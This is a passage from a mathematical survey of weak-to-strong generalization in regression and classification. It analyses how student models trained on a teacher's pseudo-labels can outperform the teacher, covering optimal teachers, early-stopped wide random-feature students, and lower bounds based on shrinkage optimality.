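L_S = L_T + (σ²Ω + Σ_kept λ_i ζ_i² β_i²)/(1 − Ω),

where the sum runs over the directions that the teacher keeps. The extra term cannot be negative. A student can thus beat the same student trained on true labels and still be less accurate than its teacher. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 images, Ildiz and colleagues observed the opposite pattern, with students that beat their teachers but not the student trained on true labels.

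### An example with 200 labels

Suppose the spectrum falls as λ_i = i^(-2), with infinitely many features and n_S = 200. Then Ω is close to one half, and the effective ridge τ is about (π/400)², or 0.00006. This is roughly the variance of the 127th direction, so the ratio u = τ/λ_i is about (i/127)². The best teacher multiplies the target's i-th coefficient by (1 + u)/(1 + u²).

The table gives coefficients as multiples of the target's coefficient in the same direction.

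| Direction | Average student, true labels | Best teacher | Average student, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 82 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| 127 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 198 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The best teacher's coefficients are larger than the true ones in roughly the first 127 directions. The exaggeration peaks at 21%, near direction 82. It is smaller in stronger directions because there is less shrinkage to correct, and in weaker ones because the correction adds more variance. A teacher that can only keep or drop directions should keep roughly the first 198, up to the point where the best teacher's coefficient falls to half the true one.

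Both cut-offs grow in proportion to the number of labels. Ildiz and colleagues show that exaggeration ends near direction C_1 n_S and that the best subset ends near C_2 n_S, where

C_1 = a sin(π/a) / (π (a − 1)^(1/a)) and C_2 = a sin(π/a) / (π (√a − 1)^(1/a)).

For a = 2, these constants are 0.64 and 0.99. A teacher should use fewer directions when its student has less data. With 20 labels instead of 200, the best teacher would exaggerate in only about 13 directions, and the best subset would contain about 20.

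How much the student gains depends on the target. The next table gives noise-free risks for two targets, whose signals λ_i β_i² fall as i^(-3) and i^(-1.5). The risks are relative to that of the student trained on true labels, and come from the formula with sums over directions replaced by integrals.

| | Signal falls as i^(-3) | Signal falls as i^(-1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on true labels | 1 | 1 |
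| Student of the best teacher | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Student of the best subset teacher | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Best teacher itself | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Best subset teacher itself | 0.21 | 0.48 |

When the signal decays slowly, much of it lies in directions that the student cannot learn from 200 examples, and dropping those directions gives nearly all of the benefit. When the signal decays quickly, those directions contain little of it, and most of the benefit comes from exaggerating the strong directions. In all four cases the teacher is more accurate than its student, so none is weak-to-strong generalization in the strict sense.

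### Why the exponent does not change

Ildiz and colleagues then let n_S grow. They assume that the spectrum falls as i^(-a) and the signal λ_i β_i² as i^(-b), with both exponents above one. (The exponent b has no subscript and is unrelated to the teacher's coefficients b_i. In the notation of the source and capacity conditions, b = 1 + 2ar.) With true labels, the student's risk falls as

- n_S^(-(b−1)) if b < 2a + 1,
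- n_S^(-2a) if b > 2a + 1.

With the best teacher, it falls at exactly the same rates. The same holds for the best subset of directions.

The rate for slowly decaying targets comes from signal that the student has too few labels to learn. With n_S labels, the student learns little beyond roughly the first n_S directions, and the remaining signal totals about n_S^(-(b−1)). A better teacher can reduce the disturbance this signal causes, but cannot make the student learn it.

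For rapidly decaying targets, nearly all the signal is in the strongest directions, and the student's risk comes from losing a small fraction ζ_i of each coefficient. This fraction shrinks as n_S^(-a), and the error is proportional to its square. The best teacher could correct for this loss almost perfectly and remove nearly all the bias, but the variance would remain. The variance is also proportional to ζ_i², so the total risk falls no faster than before.

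The risk formula also gives a short proof. In each direction, the noise-free risk under the best teacher, divided by the noise-free risk under true labels, is

Ω / ((1 − ζ_i)² + Ω ζ_i²/(1 − Ω)).

This ratio is never below the smaller of Ω and 1 − Ω. For a power-law spectrum, Ω tends to (a − 1)/a as the number of labels grows, so the ratio cannot tend to zero. The best teacher can cut the noise-free risk by at most a factor of two for a = 2 and five for a = 5. The bound holds for any target, even if the signal does not follow a power law.

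Ildiz and colleagues instead drop the bias, which cannot be negative, and bound the variance from below. This would fail for an arbitrary teacher, because a teacher whose coefficients are all zero causes no variance when the labels have no noise. They can do it because they have an explicit formula for the best teacher.

For slowly decaying targets, they count only the directions between the two cut-offs (about 127 to 198 in the example). Their number is proportional to n_S. In each direction, ζ_i and the teacher's factor stay within fixed bounds, and the signal is of order n_S^(-b). Together, these directions contribute a variance of order n_S · n_S^(-b) = n_S^(-(b−1)).

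For rapidly decaying targets, the lower bound comes from the directions up to the first cut-off, where ζ_i² is of order i^(2a) n_S^(-2a). The variance is therefore of order n_S^(-2a) times the sum of i^(2a−b), which stays finite because b exceeds 2a + 1. In both cases the lower bound matches the rate that earlier work found for true labels. The best teacher cannot do worse than true labels, so its rate is the same.

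The result requires the noise variance σ² to fall at least as fast as the risk would without noise. If the noise were constant, both students' risks would level off near (a − 1)σ², the error from noise that an interpolator with a power-law spectrum cannot average away, and there would be no decay to compare. A better teacher does not reduce this part of the error, because the noise enters after the teacher makes its predictions.

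The best teacher can usefully reduce the amount of data needed even if the exponent stays the same. For the signal that falls as i^(-3), the noise-free risk falls as n_S^(-2), so a 21% reduction in risk is equivalent to having about 13% more true labels. For the signal that falls as i^(-1.5), the risk falls only as n_S^(-0.5), so a 38% reduction is equivalent to having 2.6 times as many true labels. In both cases, the proportion of data saved stays the same as the dataset grows.

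Simulations by Ildiz and colleagues are consistent with these rates. They vary the sample size n_S from 50 to 450 and plot risk against it on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line. The plots are nearly straight with 5,000 features, but with 500 they bend as n_S approaches the number of features, where the power-law approximation no longer applies.

The result compares a student trained without a ridge penalty to one trained on true labels. Wu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on this paper, later found that with a ridge penalty, the student's exponent can improve on the teacher's.

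### A related claim about covariate shift

Ildiz and colleagues also link the choice of teacher to covariate shift, in which a model trains on inputs from one distribution and is tested on inputs from another. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) studies the minimum-norm interpolator in this setting. Suppose training and test inputs have the same principal directions but different variances along them. Multiplying a test input's component along each direction i by a suitable factor A_i gives the input the distribution of a training input. A teacher with coefficients A_i β_i would give the original input the true label of the rescaled one.

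From this, Ildiz and colleagues claim that for every such shift there is a teacher that gives the student the same risk, and they conclude that a favorable shift cannot improve the exponent either. Their proof has a gap, because it matches the labels in the two problems but not the resulting students. Suppose the shift doubles every input, so that the matching teacher has coefficients 2β_i. Without noise, a student trained on the original inputs with this teacher's labels learns weights twice as large as those of a student trained on the doubled inputs. The two students generally have different risks, even though their labels are the same. The proof therefore does not establish the equivalence, but the result on exponents for teachers does not depend on it.

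### When the teacher must learn from data

The best teacher is a theoretical benchmark, since building it requires knowing the target. The factors that multiply β_i depend only on the spectrum and n_S, so one could calculate them from unlabeled inputs. But applying them requires the true coefficients, and anyone who had those would not need a student.

Ildiz and colleagues therefore also analyze a teacher that is trained on data. In their main two-stage model, the teacher is itself a minimum-norm interpolator, fitted to n_T < p true labels with noise of variance σ_T². They apply Han and Xu's theorem first to the teacher and then to the student. The two models can have different input distributions, but the formula is simpler if they share a spectrum.

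Let τ_T be the teacher's effective ridge, which solves the usual equation with n_T in place of n_S, and let k_i = λ_i/(λ_i + τ_T) be the fraction of the target's coefficient that the average teacher keeps. Let E_T be the teacher's mean squared error on a fresh noisy true label. The student's risk is then approximately

L_S = Σ_i λ_i (1 − (1 − ζ_i) k_i)² β_i² + (E_T/n_T) Σ_i (1 − ζ_i)² k_i² + Ω E_S.

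The terms are, in order, the bias, the teacher's random error as the student copies it, and the random error that the student's own sample adds. The two error levels are

E_T = (σ_T² + Σ_i λ_i (1 − k_i)² β_i²)/(1 − Ω_T),

E_S = (σ² + Σ_i ζ_i² k_i² (λ_i β_i² + E_T/n_T))/(1 − Ω),

where Ω_T = (1/n_T) Σ_i k_i² is the teacher's counterpart of Ω. In simulations with 100 features, equal numbers of labels in both stages and four different power-law spectra, the formula agreed well with the measured risk.

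The signal passes through two filters, so on average the student keeps only a fraction (1 − ζ_i) k_i of each true coefficient. This kind of teacher shrinks the target in every direction, on average. It can match how the best teacher shrinks weak directions but not how it exaggerates strong ones, so there it adds to the bias that the best teacher would reduce. Its random errors further raise the student's risk.

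A teacher with all p features and more true labels than features does not shrink the target. Its coefficients are right on average, with some random error. Ildiz and colleagues show that a student trained on this teacher's labels cannot beat one trained on true labels, because both students have the same bias and the teacher's random errors add to the variance.

A teacher with fewer features has better prospects. If a subset of directions would beat true labels with the exact coefficients, then a teacher that fits only those features also beats them once n_T is large enough. Whoever builds this teacher doesn't need to know the target in advance, but does have to choose the features according to the spectrum and the student's sample size. Ildiz and colleagues prove that a sufficient n_T exists but do not give a general formula for it. The comparison also does not account for the teacher's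 n_T true labels, because the competing student trains on only n_S true labels, however many the teacher used.

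## Wide random-feature students stopped early (March 2025)

The student models in Ildiz and colleagues' work had fewer pseudo-labels than features, so they could not fully copy their teachers. In March 2025, Medvedev and colleagues removed this limit by giving the student unlimited pseudo-labels and enough capacity to reproduce its teacher exactly. Such a student can only outperform its teacher if training stops early. The researchers proved that in some cases early stopping reduces the student's risk to roughly the square of the teacher's, for example to about 0.0001 when the teacher's is 0.01. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025.

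The teacher trains on unlimited noise-free labels, so its narrow width m_T is its only source of error. The student's only advantage is that it is far wider. It trains by gradient flow (training with infinitesimal steps) from zero weights until a chosen time T. The proofs assume an infinitely wide student, and Medvedev and colleagues state that the results extend to finite students that are wide enough. They scale the target so that predicting zero everywhere has a risk of one.

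### How a narrow teacher spreads its error

The simplest version has linear units, σ(z) = z, with Gaussian first-layer weights and Gaussian inputs of unequal variances. The inputs can also represent features computed by the lower layers of a larger network. A network of linear units can only represent linear functions, but its width still matters because, with fewer units than inputs, the teacher's coefficients have to be a combination of its m_T random first-layer weight vectors.

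Suppose the target is the first input coordinate. Every unit that responds to this coordinate also responds to all the others, by random amounts. The teacher therefore can't fit the first coordinate without including some contribution from the others, and the fewer units it has, the less of that contribution it can cancel. Its best approximation is the orthogonal projection of the target onto the set of functions its units can form.

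The size of the damage follows from the geometry. In a projection, the remaining error is uncorrelated with the prediction. The teacher's coefficient along the target is then exactly 1 − L_T, and its risk splits into

L_T = L_T² + L_T (1 − L_T).

The first part is the teacher's shortfall along the target, and the second is its error in other directions. For instance, a teacher with a risk of 0.05 has a coefficient of 0.95 along the target. The shortfall contributes only 0.0025 to the risk, and error in other directions contributes the remaining 0.0475, or 95%.

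A student that kept the teacher's component along the target and dropped all the spill would have a risk of L_T². It could not remove the shortfall too, because early stopping only shrinks coefficients and this one is already too small. (Medvedev and colleagues also prove that no student of this kind can improve on the square by more than a constant factor.)

### Stopping between two time scales

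Gradient training from zero learns high-variance directions first. If the target lies in those directions and most of the spill lies in low-variance ones, the student will at some point have learned nearly all of the signal and little else.

In one example, the target lies along a single direction of variance 1, and 1,000 other directions have variance 0.01. For a teacher with 100 units, the effective-ridge equation from the first section gives ν ≈ 0.091 and a risk of ν/(1 + ν) ≈ 0.083. Of this risk, 0.007 comes from the shortfall along the target and 0.076 from the spill. The table shows how a student changes during training.

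| Training time | Copied in the signal direction | Copied in each other direction | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.177 |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 0.017 |
| 7.1 | 99.9% | 7% | 0.0074 |
| 30 | 100% | 26% | 0.012 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.083 |

The time 7.1 is log m_T + log(1/L_T), the stopping time Medvedev and colleagues use in their proof for this kind of spectrum. At that time, the student's risk is eleven times lower than the teacher's and close to L_T² = 0.0069. The exact stopping time matters little here, since the student is more accurate than its teacher at any time after about 1.5. But the advantage later shrinks and disappears at convergence.

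### The general bound and what it needs

Medvedev and colleagues turn this mechanism into a bound that holds for any teacher with fixed features, random or not, as long as the teacher minimizes its risk. Let the target lie in the first K principal directions, and choose any cut-off S that is at least K. For every stopping time T, the student's risk satisfies

L_S ≤ (1 − κ_S) L_T + (λ_{S+1} T)² κ_S L_T + e^(−λ_K T) / (2 − e^(−λ_K T)).

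At least a fraction κ_S of the teacher's error lies beyond direction S. The number κ_S is between zero and one and depends only on the teacher's units and the principal directions.

The proof splits the directions into three ranges. In the first K directions, the student has not quite finished learning the signal, which adds at most the last term of the bound. Directions K + 1 to S contain no signal, so the student's error there is at most the teacher's. Beyond S, the student has copied at most a fraction λ_{S+1} T of the spill, which gives the middle term. In the example above, with K = S = 1 and the exact share of error 1 − L_T in place of κ_S, the bound is 0.0078, just above the actual value of 0.0074.

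The bound is useful only if λ_K T is large while λ_{S+1} T is small, so the variance must drop a long way between directions K and S + 1. The drop doesn't have to occur between neighboring directions, but a gradual drop weakens the bound. Suppose the spectrum falls as i^(-2) and the target lies in the first ten directions. The student must train until about T = 700 to learn 99.9% of the tenth direction. By then it has copied up to 10% of the teacher's coefficient even in direction 84, and the bound counts all of the teacher's error in directions 11 to 83 as copied.

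The target also has to lie in the leading directions, because early stopping discards any signal further down the spectrum along with the spill. And since T depends on λ_K, choosing when to stop requires knowing roughly how far down the target reaches.

The remaining task is to show that κ_S is close to one, meaning that nearly all of the teacher's error is spill beyond the cut-off. For random units, Medvedev and colleagues prove that, with high probability, 1 − κ_S is at most of order

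(Σ_{i≤S} λ_i) (Σ_{i>S} λ_i) log²(m_T) / (λ_S² m_T).

This falls as the teacher gets wider. It grows with the total variance beyond the cut-off, because each unit then picks up more unwanted input along with the signal.

### The theorem for linear units

The first theorem for linear units uses a spectrum with two levels. The first k directions have variance 1 and contain the whole target, and the other d − k have variance (d − k)^(-2/3). The teacher has m_T = (d − k)^(2/3) units, so the lower variance equals 1/m_T. (The example above is the case k = 1, d = 1,001.) If d exceeds k + Ck³ for a certain constant C, and training stops at a time of order log m_T, then

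L_S ≤ k · L_T², up to constant and logarithmic factors,

with probability at least 0.99 for all teacher widths at once. The teacher's risk falls roughly as m_T^(-1/2) and the student's as 1/m_T. For a teacher with 10,000 units, this means risks of about 0.01 and 0.0001. The performance gap recovered tends to one.

The factor k is probably an artifact of the proof. (The bounds in the proof actually combine to give k², because the lower bound on the teacher's risk is too small by a factor of k.) Since all the leading directions have the same variance, we can rotate them so that the target lies along one of them. The calculation for k = 1 then applies, apart from a little leakage into the other k − 1 leading directions. In simulations with k = 10 and k = 100, Medvedev and colleagues found that L_S/L_T² approaches 1 for wide teachers, as it does for k = 1.

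Both risks in this theorem vanish as the networks grow. One might object that in practice larger models take on harder problems and keep making errors. Medvedev and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the number of low-variance directions grows faster, as α m_T², for a constant α of one's choice. The target is again the first coordinate. In sufficiently high dimension, with probability at least 0.99,

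L_T > 0.98 α/(1 + α) and L_S ≤ 100 L_T².

The teacher's risk now stays near α/(1 + α) at any size. The constant 100 makes the guarantee weak, since it ensures an improvement only when the teacher's risk is below 0.01. At α = 0.001, the teacher's risk is about 0.001 and the student's is at most about 0.0001. At α = 0.1, the bound on the student's risk is close to 1, the risk of predicting zero. However, the split of the teacher's error suggests that a student stopped at a good time would have a risk near L_T² ≈ 0.008.

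### Spherical harmonics

The second model uses ReLU units, with inputs and first-layer weights spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions. The principal directions are now spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle. A harmonic of degree k is a polynomial of degree k, restricted to the sphere, that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. Harmonics of degree 0 are constants, those of degree 1 are linear functions, and those of degree 2 include products such as x_1 x_2 and differences such as x_1² − x_2².

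All harmonics of the same degree have the same variance, because rotating the sphere changes neither the inputs nor the distribution of the weights. The spectrum therefore drops in steps from each degree to the next. For fixed k and large d, the number of harmonics of degree k grows as d^k, and the variance of each falls as d^(-(k+1)). The table gives the values for d = 32.

| Degree | Number of harmonics | Variance of each | Time to learn, 1/variance |
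|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0051 | 200 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.00024 | 4,100 |
| 2 | 527 | 0.0000046 | 216,000 |
| 4 | 51,832 | 0.0000000038 | 264 million |

Degree 3 is missing because its variance is zero, as it is for every higher odd degree. The ReLU of z equals z/2 + |z|/2, the sum of a linear function and an even one, so a ReLU network without bias terms cannot represent an odd cubic. The ReLU theorem therefore covers only even polynomials, with or without an added linear function.

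The student has time to learn one degree before the next because of the drops between degrees. Learning a linear target in 32 dimensions takes a training time of a few multiples of 4,100, and by then the student has barely begun to learn the teacher's spill in degree 2. For a quadratic target, the next drop is more than a factor of 1,000.

### The theorem for ReLU units

Let the target be an even polynomial of degree at most k, where k is even, or the sum of such a polynomial and a linear function. Let the teacher have at least on the order of d^(2k) units. Medvedev and colleagues prove that for some stopping time of order log m_T, with probability at least 1 − 3/m_T,

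L_S ≤ C · (log² m_T + log² L_T) / √m_T · L_T,

where C depends on d and k. The student's advantage over its teacher thus grows without limit as the teacher gets wider. A similar bound holds for any activation function that is bounded between −1 and 1.

The required width comes from the bound on κ_S. Oliveira and Paquette evaluate it for a degree-k target when the student stops just after learning degree k, and find that 1 − κ_S is of order d^(2k)/m_T, up to logarithms. The bound therefore shows no improvement until m_T exceeds d^(2k), which is about a million units for a quadratic target in 32 dimensions, although only 560 harmonics have degree 2 or less. Their later analysis requires far fewer units and gives a larger gain, but it relies on an unproven approximation.

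The factor 1/√m_T comes from balancing two error terms. Moving the cut-off to a higher degree s leaves the student less time to learn the spill beyond it, but also lowers the share of the spill guaranteed to lie there. Medvedev and colleagues let s grow slowly with m_T, so that the variance at the cut-off falls as m_T^(-1/4). Both error terms are then of order 1/√m_T times the teacher's risk, up to logarithmic factors.

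To write the student's risk as a power of the teacher's, one also needs to know that the teacher's risk does not fall too fast with width. Medvedev and colleagues show that for d above 200 it falls no faster than about m_T^(-1.02), but only by assuming Gaussian universality. The factor 1/√m_T is then at most about L_T^0.49, which gives

L_S ≤ L_T^1.49, up to constants and logarithms.

The exponent comes closer to 1.5 in higher dimensions. At d = 32, the same argument gives only 1.44.

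This result describes the limit of infinite width in a fixed dimension d. The power law behind the 1.02 holds only for harmonics of degree well above d. In 200 dimensions there are more than 10^118 harmonics of degree 200, and a teacher would need more units than that before its risk followed the power law. For teachers of realistic size, the theorem is evidence about the mechanism but does not give a usable exponent.

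### Gaussian universality

For a ReLU unit with first-layer weights u, the coefficient on each harmonic is a fixed multiple of that harmonic's value at u. In 32 dimensions, the 32 numbers in u therefore determine all 51,832 degree-4 coefficients. These coefficients are uncorrelated across random draws of u but far from independent.

Gaussian universality is the assumption that this dependence doesn't affect the risk. If it holds, replacing the harmonics with independent Gaussian variables of the same variances leaves the expected risk unchanged. The ReLU network then behaves like a linear network with infinitely many inputs, which have the same variances as the harmonics. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) makes the same substitution for ridge regression on random features.

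Precedent, partial proofs and experiments support the assumption. Medvedev and colleagues cite *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021), in which Simon and colleagues point out that many properties of large random matrices depend only on the means and variances of the entries, much as sums of many independent variables look Gaussian whatever the variables are. Oliveira and Paquette cite a 2023 proof by Hu and Lu for random-feature models in which the dimension, the number of samples and the number of units grow in proportion, but the teachers in the ReLU theorem are much wider, with at least d^(2k) units. Oliveira and Paquette also cite Defilippis and colleagues (2024), who prove an accurate risk formula for random-feature ridge regression under conditions on the features and the spectrum. With unlimited data, this formula matches the one Medvedev and colleagues use for the teacher.

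Universality does not always hold. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies random-feature models that behave differently from their Gaussian counterparts under quadratic scaling, and proposes a conditional Gaussian model instead.

For these ReLU networks, only the exponent in the theorem depends on the assumption. The proof that the student's risk is smaller than the teacher's by a factor of order 1/√m_T does not use it, and neither do the results for linear units, where the weights are already Gaussian.

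### Simulations

For the ReLU model, Medvedev and colleagues trained students with 16,384 units on the predictions of teachers with 16 to 256 units. The inputs had 32 dimensions and the target was linear. They repeated each run with five random seeds. With a suitable stopping time, the ratio L_S/L_T fell as the teacher got wider, but training to convergence removed the gain. They then fitted the student's lowest risk at each teacher width as a power of the teacher's risk, and the exponent was above 1.49.

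All of these teachers have fewer than d² = 1,024 units, the order of width that the proof would require for a linear target, so the gains appear at widths well below those where the theorem guarantees them. The formulas of Oliveira and Paquette, which assume Gaussian universality, give a risk of about 0.033 for a teacher with 256 units and about 0.0018 for an infinitely wide student stopped at the best time. The student's risk is 19 times lower, but still somewhat above L_T² = 0.0011.

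The fitted exponent was even higher with 64 input dimensions. With 16 dimensions, the best stopping time changed abruptly as the teacher got wider, which Medvedev and colleagues attribute to the student being too narrow. As evidence, they report that students with 8,192 and 16,384 units differed most where the teacher's risk was smallest. They lacked the GPU memory to test wider students, but they consider an exponent of 2 plausible for ReLU networks as well.

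For linear units, they could simulate an infinitely wide student directly from the filter for gradient training. With the theorem's two-level spectrum, the fitted exponent was very close to 2 even for moderately sized networks.

The fits for ReLU networks use the best stopping time for each teacher. Finding that time requires measuring the student's risk against the true target. The fits therefore show how much early stopping can achieve, but someone with only pseudo-labels would have to choose the stopping time another way.

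## How far a student can exceed its teacher

A student with linear units cannot exceed the exponent of 2 that appeared in the simulations. Medvedev and colleagues prove that its risk is at least ¾ L_T², whatever features it has. A teacher with a risk of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with a risk of 0.01 but not 0.001, and a teacher that barely improves on predicting zero cannot produce a good student. This limit applies to squared error, so it does not contradict *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024), in which a student reaches nearly perfect classification accuracy from labels that are close to random guesses.

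### Shrinkage optimality

The proof uses only one property of the two training rules, which is that they produce shrinkage-optimal predictors. A predictor is shrinkage-optimal if multiplying all its predictions by the same number between zero and one cannot reduce their expected squared error relative to its training labels. This expectation is over all inputs, not just those in a training set.

Write ⟨f, g⟩ for the average of f(x)g(x) over inputs, and ‖f‖² for ⟨f, f⟩. If f is the predictor and g the function that supplies its labels, the squared error of αf is

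α²‖f‖² − 2α⟨f, g⟩ + ‖g‖².

This is a parabola in α with its minimum at ⟨f, g⟩/‖f‖². Scaling down is useless exactly when the minimum lies at one or above, which means

‖f‖² ≤ ⟨f, g⟩.

Gradient training from zero satisfies the condition ‖f‖² ≤ ⟨f, g⟩ at every stopping time. Its spectral filter s_i always lies between zero and one, so for labels with coefficients b_i, ‖f‖² = Σ_i λ_i s_i² b_i² is at most ⟨f, g⟩ = Σ_i λ_i s_i b_i². The same argument covers ridge regression with unlimited labels. More generally, the condition holds for the best fit within any convex set of predictors that contains zero, and for training with any convex penalty that is smallest at zero. A teacher that minimizes its risk over its own features also satisfies it, with equality.

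### The lower bound

The condition confines f to a ball whose diameter runs from zero to g. The student f_S therefore lies in a ball with center f_T/2 and radius ‖f_T‖/2, where f_T is the teacher. It remains to find how close this ball can come to the target f*.

Scale the target so that ‖f*‖ = 1. The squared distance from the target to the center of the student's ball is

‖f* − f_T/2‖² = (2 + 2L_T − ‖f_T‖²)/4.

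Subtracting the radius from this distance gives the closest possible approach:

L_S ≥ ¼ (√(2 + 2L_T − ‖f_T‖²) − ‖f_T‖)².

A larger teacher would allow a better student, but the teacher's own shrinkage optimality limits its size. Its risk is L_T = 1 − 2⟨f_T, f*⟩ + ‖f_T‖², which is at most 1 − ‖f_T‖², so ‖f_T‖² is at most 1 − L_T. Substituting this largest value gives the theorem:

L_S ≥ ¼ (√(1 + 3L_T) − √(1 − L_T))² ≥ ¾ L_T².

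The simpler bound ¾ L_T² is exact at L_T = 2/3. For small L_T, the full expression is close to L_T². The table also includes a weaker limit for chains of students, derived in the next subsection.

| Teacher's risk | Lowest possible risk for one student | Lower limit for a chain of students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
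| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A student can improve more on a good teacher than on a poor one. Its risk can be lower than the teacher's by a factor of at most about 11 when the teacher's risk L_T is 0.1, and at most 1.4 when L_T is 0.9. The student's risk can approach zero only if the teacher's does.

The limit holds even when the student has better features. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives an example where the teacher gets the true label mixed with noise, while one of the student's features is the true label itself. The student fits its pseudo-labels almost perfectly, yet its error is 0.16, exactly the square of the teacher's 0.4. It learns a coefficient of only 0.6 for the right feature because, as with narrow teachers, it inherits the teacher's shortfall along the target.

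For L_T = 0.4, the theorem would allow a risk of 0.126. A student can get below L_T² if its feature also contains some of the teacher's error. At L_T = 0.9, a student whose only feature is the target has a risk of 0.81. A student whose only feature has a correlation of 0.85 with the target, and otherwise consists of the teacher's error, reaches the limit of 0.65. It reproduces some of the error but learns twice as much of the target as the first student. In the approximate formulas of Oliveira and Paquette, this advantage disappears and the limit is L_T².

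The condition on the teacher matters as much as the condition on the student. In the example from the first section, a teacher with a risk of 0.09 had a student with a risk of 0.00026, far below the minimum of 0.0075 under the theorem. That teacher was not shrinkage-optimal, because its errors made its predictions too large overall. Multiplying them by 0.92 would have reduced its risk to 0.083. A teacher that fits a limited number of noisy labels can have the same defect. This is why a student's risk can fall to zero in Wu and colleagues' results while its teacher's risk does not.

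### Chains of students

Medvedev and colleagues also consider a chain in which each student trains on the previous student's predictions. The theorem covers each step but not the whole chain, because the last student may not be shrinkage-optimal relative to the original teacher.

The chain does preserve a limit on size. Since ⟨f, g⟩ is at most ‖f‖‖g‖, the condition ‖f‖² ≤ ⟨f, g⟩ implies ‖f‖ ≤ ‖g‖. No student in the chain can be larger than the teacher, whose norm is at most √(1 − L_T), while the target has norm one. Every student therefore satisfies

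L_S ≥ (1 − √(1 − L_T))² ≥ ¼ L_T².

Long chains can come close to this limit if each student's feature points slightly more toward the target than the previous student's, but choosing such features requires knowing the target. With a teacher risk of 0.1, ten students with one well-chosen feature each can bring the risk down to 0.0032, while a single student can't get below 0.0092.

Without such a choice of features, a chain of students may not loosen the limit. If all the students share the same principal directions, their filters multiply to give another filter with fractions between zero and one, so the bound for a single student applies to the entire chain.

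### Near-perfect accuracy from nearly random labels

Wu and Sahai study binary classification with Gaussian features. They use a spiked covariance model, in which a small number k of principal directions have high variance and all the others have the same low variance. The true label is the sign of the input's component along one of the high-variance directions.

The student has p features, and each favored direction accounts for a share φ_S of their total variance. The teacher uses p_T of the same features, scaled so that each favored direction has a smaller share, φ_T. The student can therefore represent the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Both are minimum-norm interpolators. The teacher fits n_T correct labels, then labels n_S new inputs for the student using only the sign of its prediction.

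The theorem describes the limit as n_T grows and the other quantities change as powers of it. The teacher's accuracy tends to 50% if p_T n_T φ_T² tends to zero. For the student there are two phases, separated by a threshold for n_S:

max(k, 1/(p φ_S²)) / (n_T φ_T).

The student's accuracy tends to 100% if n_S exceeds the threshold by a factor of some positive power of n_T, but under the theorem it is 50%, the same as random guessing, if n_S falls short by such a factor. Suppose the student has n_T³ features, the teacher has n_T^2.5, there are n_T^0.2 favored directions, φ_S = n_T^(−1.4), and φ_T = n_T^(−2). The threshold is then n_T^1.2. With n_T^1.3 pseudo-labels, the student becomes nearly perfect while its teacher is close to guessing.

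The student improves on its teacher through an extreme form of the spectral filter described in earlier sections. It has so many more features than labels that its effective ridge is far larger than even the variances of the favored directions. In each direction, it therefore keeps only a small fraction of the teacher's coefficient, and that fraction is proportional to the direction's variance. The teacher's errors lie mostly in the many low-variance directions, so they shrink much more than the signal. More pseudo-labels also reduce the random error from the student's own sample relative to the signal.

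The formula for the threshold is probably too pessimistic. Under it, the student needs at least 1/(n_T φ_T) times as many pseudo-labels as it would correct labels, even if the teacher is almost always right and the two sets of labels are therefore nearly the same. This puts the boundary of the failure phase in doubt, but not the existence of the successful phase.

Wu and Sahai also ran simulations with 50 correct labels. The teacher's accuracy was close to 50%, and in the successful case the student's accuracy rose gradually with more pseudo-labels instead of jumping. They don't expect a jump in practice because the theorem describes only a limit and the true direction of a real task rarely coincides with a principal direction.

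### Squared error and accuracy

Multiplying all predictions by a positive number can change their squared error a lot, but it doesn't change how they classify inputs, because classification depends only on a prediction's sign. For example, suppose the target is always −1 or 1, and a predictor outputs 0.05 times the target. It classifies every input correctly, but its squared error is 0.95² ≈ 0.90, close to the error of 1 from always predicting zero.

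Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, express both kinds of error through the same two numbers. The survival SU is the fraction of the true coefficient that the predictor retains. The contamination CN is the standard deviation of everything else in its predictions. For Gaussian features and a target that lies along one direction,

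squared error = (1 − SU)² + CN²,

classification error = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(SU/CN).

Low squared error requires SU near one and CN near zero, but classification error can be low even when SU and CN are both tiny, as long as SU is much larger than CN.

A student can be much more accurate than its teacher and still have a slightly higher risk. Suppose a barely useful teacher has a survival of 0.01 and a contamination of 0.0995, which give it a risk of 0.99 and an accuracy of 53%. Suppose also that the signal direction has variance 100 and the teacher's errors lie in directions of variance 1. A ridge student with unlimited pseudo-labels and a penalty of 1,900 keeps 5% of the teacher's coefficient in the signal direction and 0.05% in the others. Its accuracy is 97%, but its risk is 0.999, slightly worse than the teacher's and well above the lower limit of 0.90.

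The successful student of Wu and Sahai is of this type. Muthukumar and colleagues analyze an interpolator trained on n correct labels in the same two-level model, with n^P features and a share n^(−h) of the variance in each favored direction. As n grows, they find three regimes:

- If h < 1, both squared error and classification error tend to zero.
- If 1 < h < (P + 1)/2, classification error tends to zero, but squared error tends to that of predicting zero.
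- If h > (P + 1)/2, the predictor fails by both measures.

Wu and Sahai's theorem assumes that n_S φ_S tends to zero, which corresponds to h > 1. Their student's predictions therefore shrink toward zero, and its squared error stays near one even as its accuracy approaches 100%. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong training cannot significantly "boost" a teacher that is only slightly better than chance. This does not conflict with Wu and Sahai's result, because it holds for squared error and not for accuracy.

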